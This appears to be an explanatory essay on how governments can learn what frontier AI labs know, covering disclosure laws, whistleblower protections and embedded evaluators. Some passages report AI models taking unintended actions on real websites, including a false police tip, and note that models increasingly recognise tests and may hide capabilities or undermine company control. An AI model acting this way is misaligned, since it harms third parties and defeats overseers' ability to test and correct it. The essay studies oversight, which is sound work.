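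A quarterly summary can easily arrive too late to tell officials anything new. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published the model's test results. If it had sent a summary just before that period, the next would have been due about six weeks after publication. The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company could comply fully without telling the state how much AI was speeding up its research.

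Huxiu notes that Illinois's law goes further by covering model development, but that the main disclosure duties in both states still begin when a company deploys a model. The states learn about training only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most of what labs do about risk remains voluntary everywhere. Companies also decide how much of a voluntary report to redact. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its risk report on Mythos Preview. It showed that text to technical employees, and promised to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the removals were appropriate. This lets someone outside the company check what the public can't see, though Anthropic picks the reviewers.

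### Two months to notice a false tip

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The public learned of it on October 9, when Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company had found that Claude took unintended actions on real websites during both tests and internal use, and that some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

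For much of those two months, Anthropic's employees apparently knew no more than the police. The police had the tip but didn't know that an AI model had written it. Anthropic presumably had a record of what the model had done, but nobody had noticed it. An official who interviewed Anthropic's staff in August would have learned nothing about the tip, but one with access to the records might have found it before the staff did.

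We can divide a regulator's delay into three parts:

delay = time to notice + time to report + time to understand

A legal deadline shortens only the second part. Suppose a company takes 50 days to notice an incident and then uses all of California's 15 days to report it, so the state hears after 65 days. With a one-day deadline, the state would hear after 51 days. If the company noticed the incident within a day but still took 15 days to report it, the state would hear after 16. Better monitoring would help far more than a stricter deadline. California's deadline probably didn't apply to the false tip, since the law counts only much more serious events as critical safety incidents.

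The Hugging Face case shows how long the other parts can take. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's team saw unusual communications during testing in May but let training continue, so some employees had a warning sign about two months before the company disclosed the hack in July. More than four months after the disclosure, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's answers. Anthropic made its own July disclosure after reviewing its earlier tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left a test environment connected to the internet, so neither had a correct picture of the test they were running.

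### Seven ways to learn what insiders know

A regulator can learn from a lab through several channels, each better suited to some kinds of knowledge than others. Apart from the legal deadline, the delays in the table are rough estimates, because nobody has measured most of them.

| Channel | What it carries | How late it arrives | How it can fail | Tried with frontier labs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
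| Documents | Private information that someone has written down | 15 days after discovery for serious incidents in California, otherwise up to several months | The company hasn't noticed a problem, or leaves it out | Yes |
| Model access | Private information about capability | Usually a few weeks before release | Too little time, or a model that behaves differently in tests | Yes |
| Staff interviews | Private information, some tacit knowledge, and forecasts | Days, if officials know when to ask | Staff are afraid to talk, or officials ask the wrong questions | Yes, by researchers and evaluators |
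| Secondments | Tacit knowledge, and any private information the lab shares | No delay during the posting, but out of date within months | The official hopes for a permanent job at the lab | No public example by a regulator |
| Resident staff | Private information and tacit knowledge | Days | The lab restricts access, or the staff adopt its assumptions | Yes, by private evaluators since November 2026 |
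| Whistleblowing | Private information that the company is hiding | Unpredictable | Employees have no protection, or misread what they saw | Yes, mostly through the press |
| Hiring former employees | Tacit knowledge and experienced judgement | Private information is months old on their first day | Confidentiality agreements, shares and old loyalties | Yes, in Britain |

In a secondment, an official works at a lab for a limited time, or a lab lends an employee to the regulator. Resident staff are inspectors who stay on site, as at American nuclear plants.

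The channels governments use most, documents and model access, convey little tacit knowledge. Officials also need someone who can interpret what they receive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more won't remove this need, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

None of the channels guarantees better judgement about where AI is going, but officials who interview staff could ask them for forecasts and score the answers later. Within a year or two, the officials would have evidence that no outsider has now about whose forecasts to trust.

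### What employees may say

The open letter that current and former lab employees published in June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, revealed little about AI itself, but it did identify a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower protection covers people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were perfectly legal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

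1. Don't make employees sign agreements that forbid them to criticise the company over risks.
2. Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former employees raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

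TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* concluded that people had left OpenAI because they were uneasy about how the company worked, not because of a secret breakthrough. If so, regulators with a safe channel to employees in 2024 would have learned more about OpenAI's safety procedures than about the pace of progress.

SB 53 turned part of the letter into law. A developer can't punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee monthly on their response to the report. But the law defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes contractors and engineers who come across something alarming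 while working on another product, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct.

SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, so it doesn't cover those who talk to a journalist, as Axios's sources at OpenAI and Anthropic did in November.

Similarly, a 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report dangers from AI even if the company had broken no law.

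The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. They can protect someone who goes public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco could use the tool, but would probably struggle to enforce these protections against an American employer.

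None of these laws clearly helps someone who wants to say that AI is progressing faster than the public realises. If a researcher sees an unreleased model do a month of good research in a day, that is important, but it may be neither illegal nor immediately dangerous. Employees can still give their opinion, as the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did, but they generally can't publish the test results behind it without their company's permission.

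### Evaluators who work inside a lab

In September 2026, leaders of several frontier labs called for something closer to resident inspectors. Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on September 12 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes this as "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

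Supporters say that testing a finished model comes too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model could also do harm inside the company long before release, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to recognise tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. In a paper from May, Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need to examine a model's internal workings, and that governments may otherwise soon be unable to verify companies' safety claims.

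*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that evaluators be embedded in labs continuously, publish a detailed report at least every three months and have a clear route for raising urgent problems. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the labs, to control what they write and to be allowed to publish where their conclusions differ from employees'. Outsiders could then see which of the employees' beliefs evaluators share after looking at the same evidence.

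OpenAI began the first pilot on November 16 with four outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the organisations will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, and can talk to the people responsible.

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
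- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including behaviour that the company's own tests missed.
- **Transluce** is spending six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

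The pilot falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, although he thinks the partners are credible and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models could act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them.

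The rule on conversations matters most for tacit knowledge. Apollo can't publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The evaluators can still use an engineer's remark to decide where to look, so they may learn much of what the engineer knows, including things they can't publish.

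None of the four organisations is a regulator, and there is no public sign that any government has stationed its own staff in a frontier lab. The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027, where it will ask how much access evaluators need, when a company may black out part of a report and whether individual evaluators should rotate.

### The case against deeper access

A frontier lab's most valuable secret may fit in one sentence, such as the fact that reasoning models worked. An evaluator who learned such a secret would still know it after joining a competitor, even if the lab had guarded its documents carefully. OpenAI's pilot includes cooling-off periods for this kind of problem. The EU requires its outside experts to keep what they learn confidential, but it can't easily tell if one of them hints at a secret.

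This objection is much stronger for training methods than for records of what models have done. A lab could show an inspector every incident report and the results of its internal tests without explaining how it trained the model. These records would probably be enough to judge most present dangers, but they would be less useful for forecasting, which also requires knowing about new training methods.

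Giving more people access to a model's weights also creates more ways to steal them. The Commission's power to switch off logging adds to this risk, because companies use the same logs to detect thieves. If evaluators work on site, the company doesn't have to send the weights anywhere, and GovAI argues that embedded evaluators can get deeper access under stronger security controls. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which Google supported, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts on how to make outside access secure.

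Regulators may find it harder to get money and people than a secure room. The Next Web reported in August that the unit using the Commission's new powers had 36 staff. If it placed two people in each of the five labs that have testing agreements with CAISI, and kept two more per lab in Brussels to question their reports, it would need 20 people. That is more than half the unit, and it doesn't include anyone to oversee the other companies. Few governments can match the labs' salaries. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but most of them work in academia.

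Access can also fail to produce useful evidence, as Brookings points out in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or labs ignore their findings. A weak inspection could be worse than none if a lab can advertise that outsiders work in its offices and the public doesn't know how little they saw.

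Some critics think the evaluators are already too close to the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, which represents several such organisations. He says its employment check misses people who recently worked for a lab or are considering a job offer from one, and that no such standard can deal with an evaluator's fear of not being invited back after a harsh report. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI even considered buying one company, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

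A government inspector has a legal right to enter and doesn't need an invitation, which is a good reason to prefer one to a private evaluator. But the Commission will have trouble finding experts who are both independent and experienced. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo, METR and Transluce are now learning how to investigate a frontier lab from the inside, and all three have had to make agreements with OpenAI to do so.
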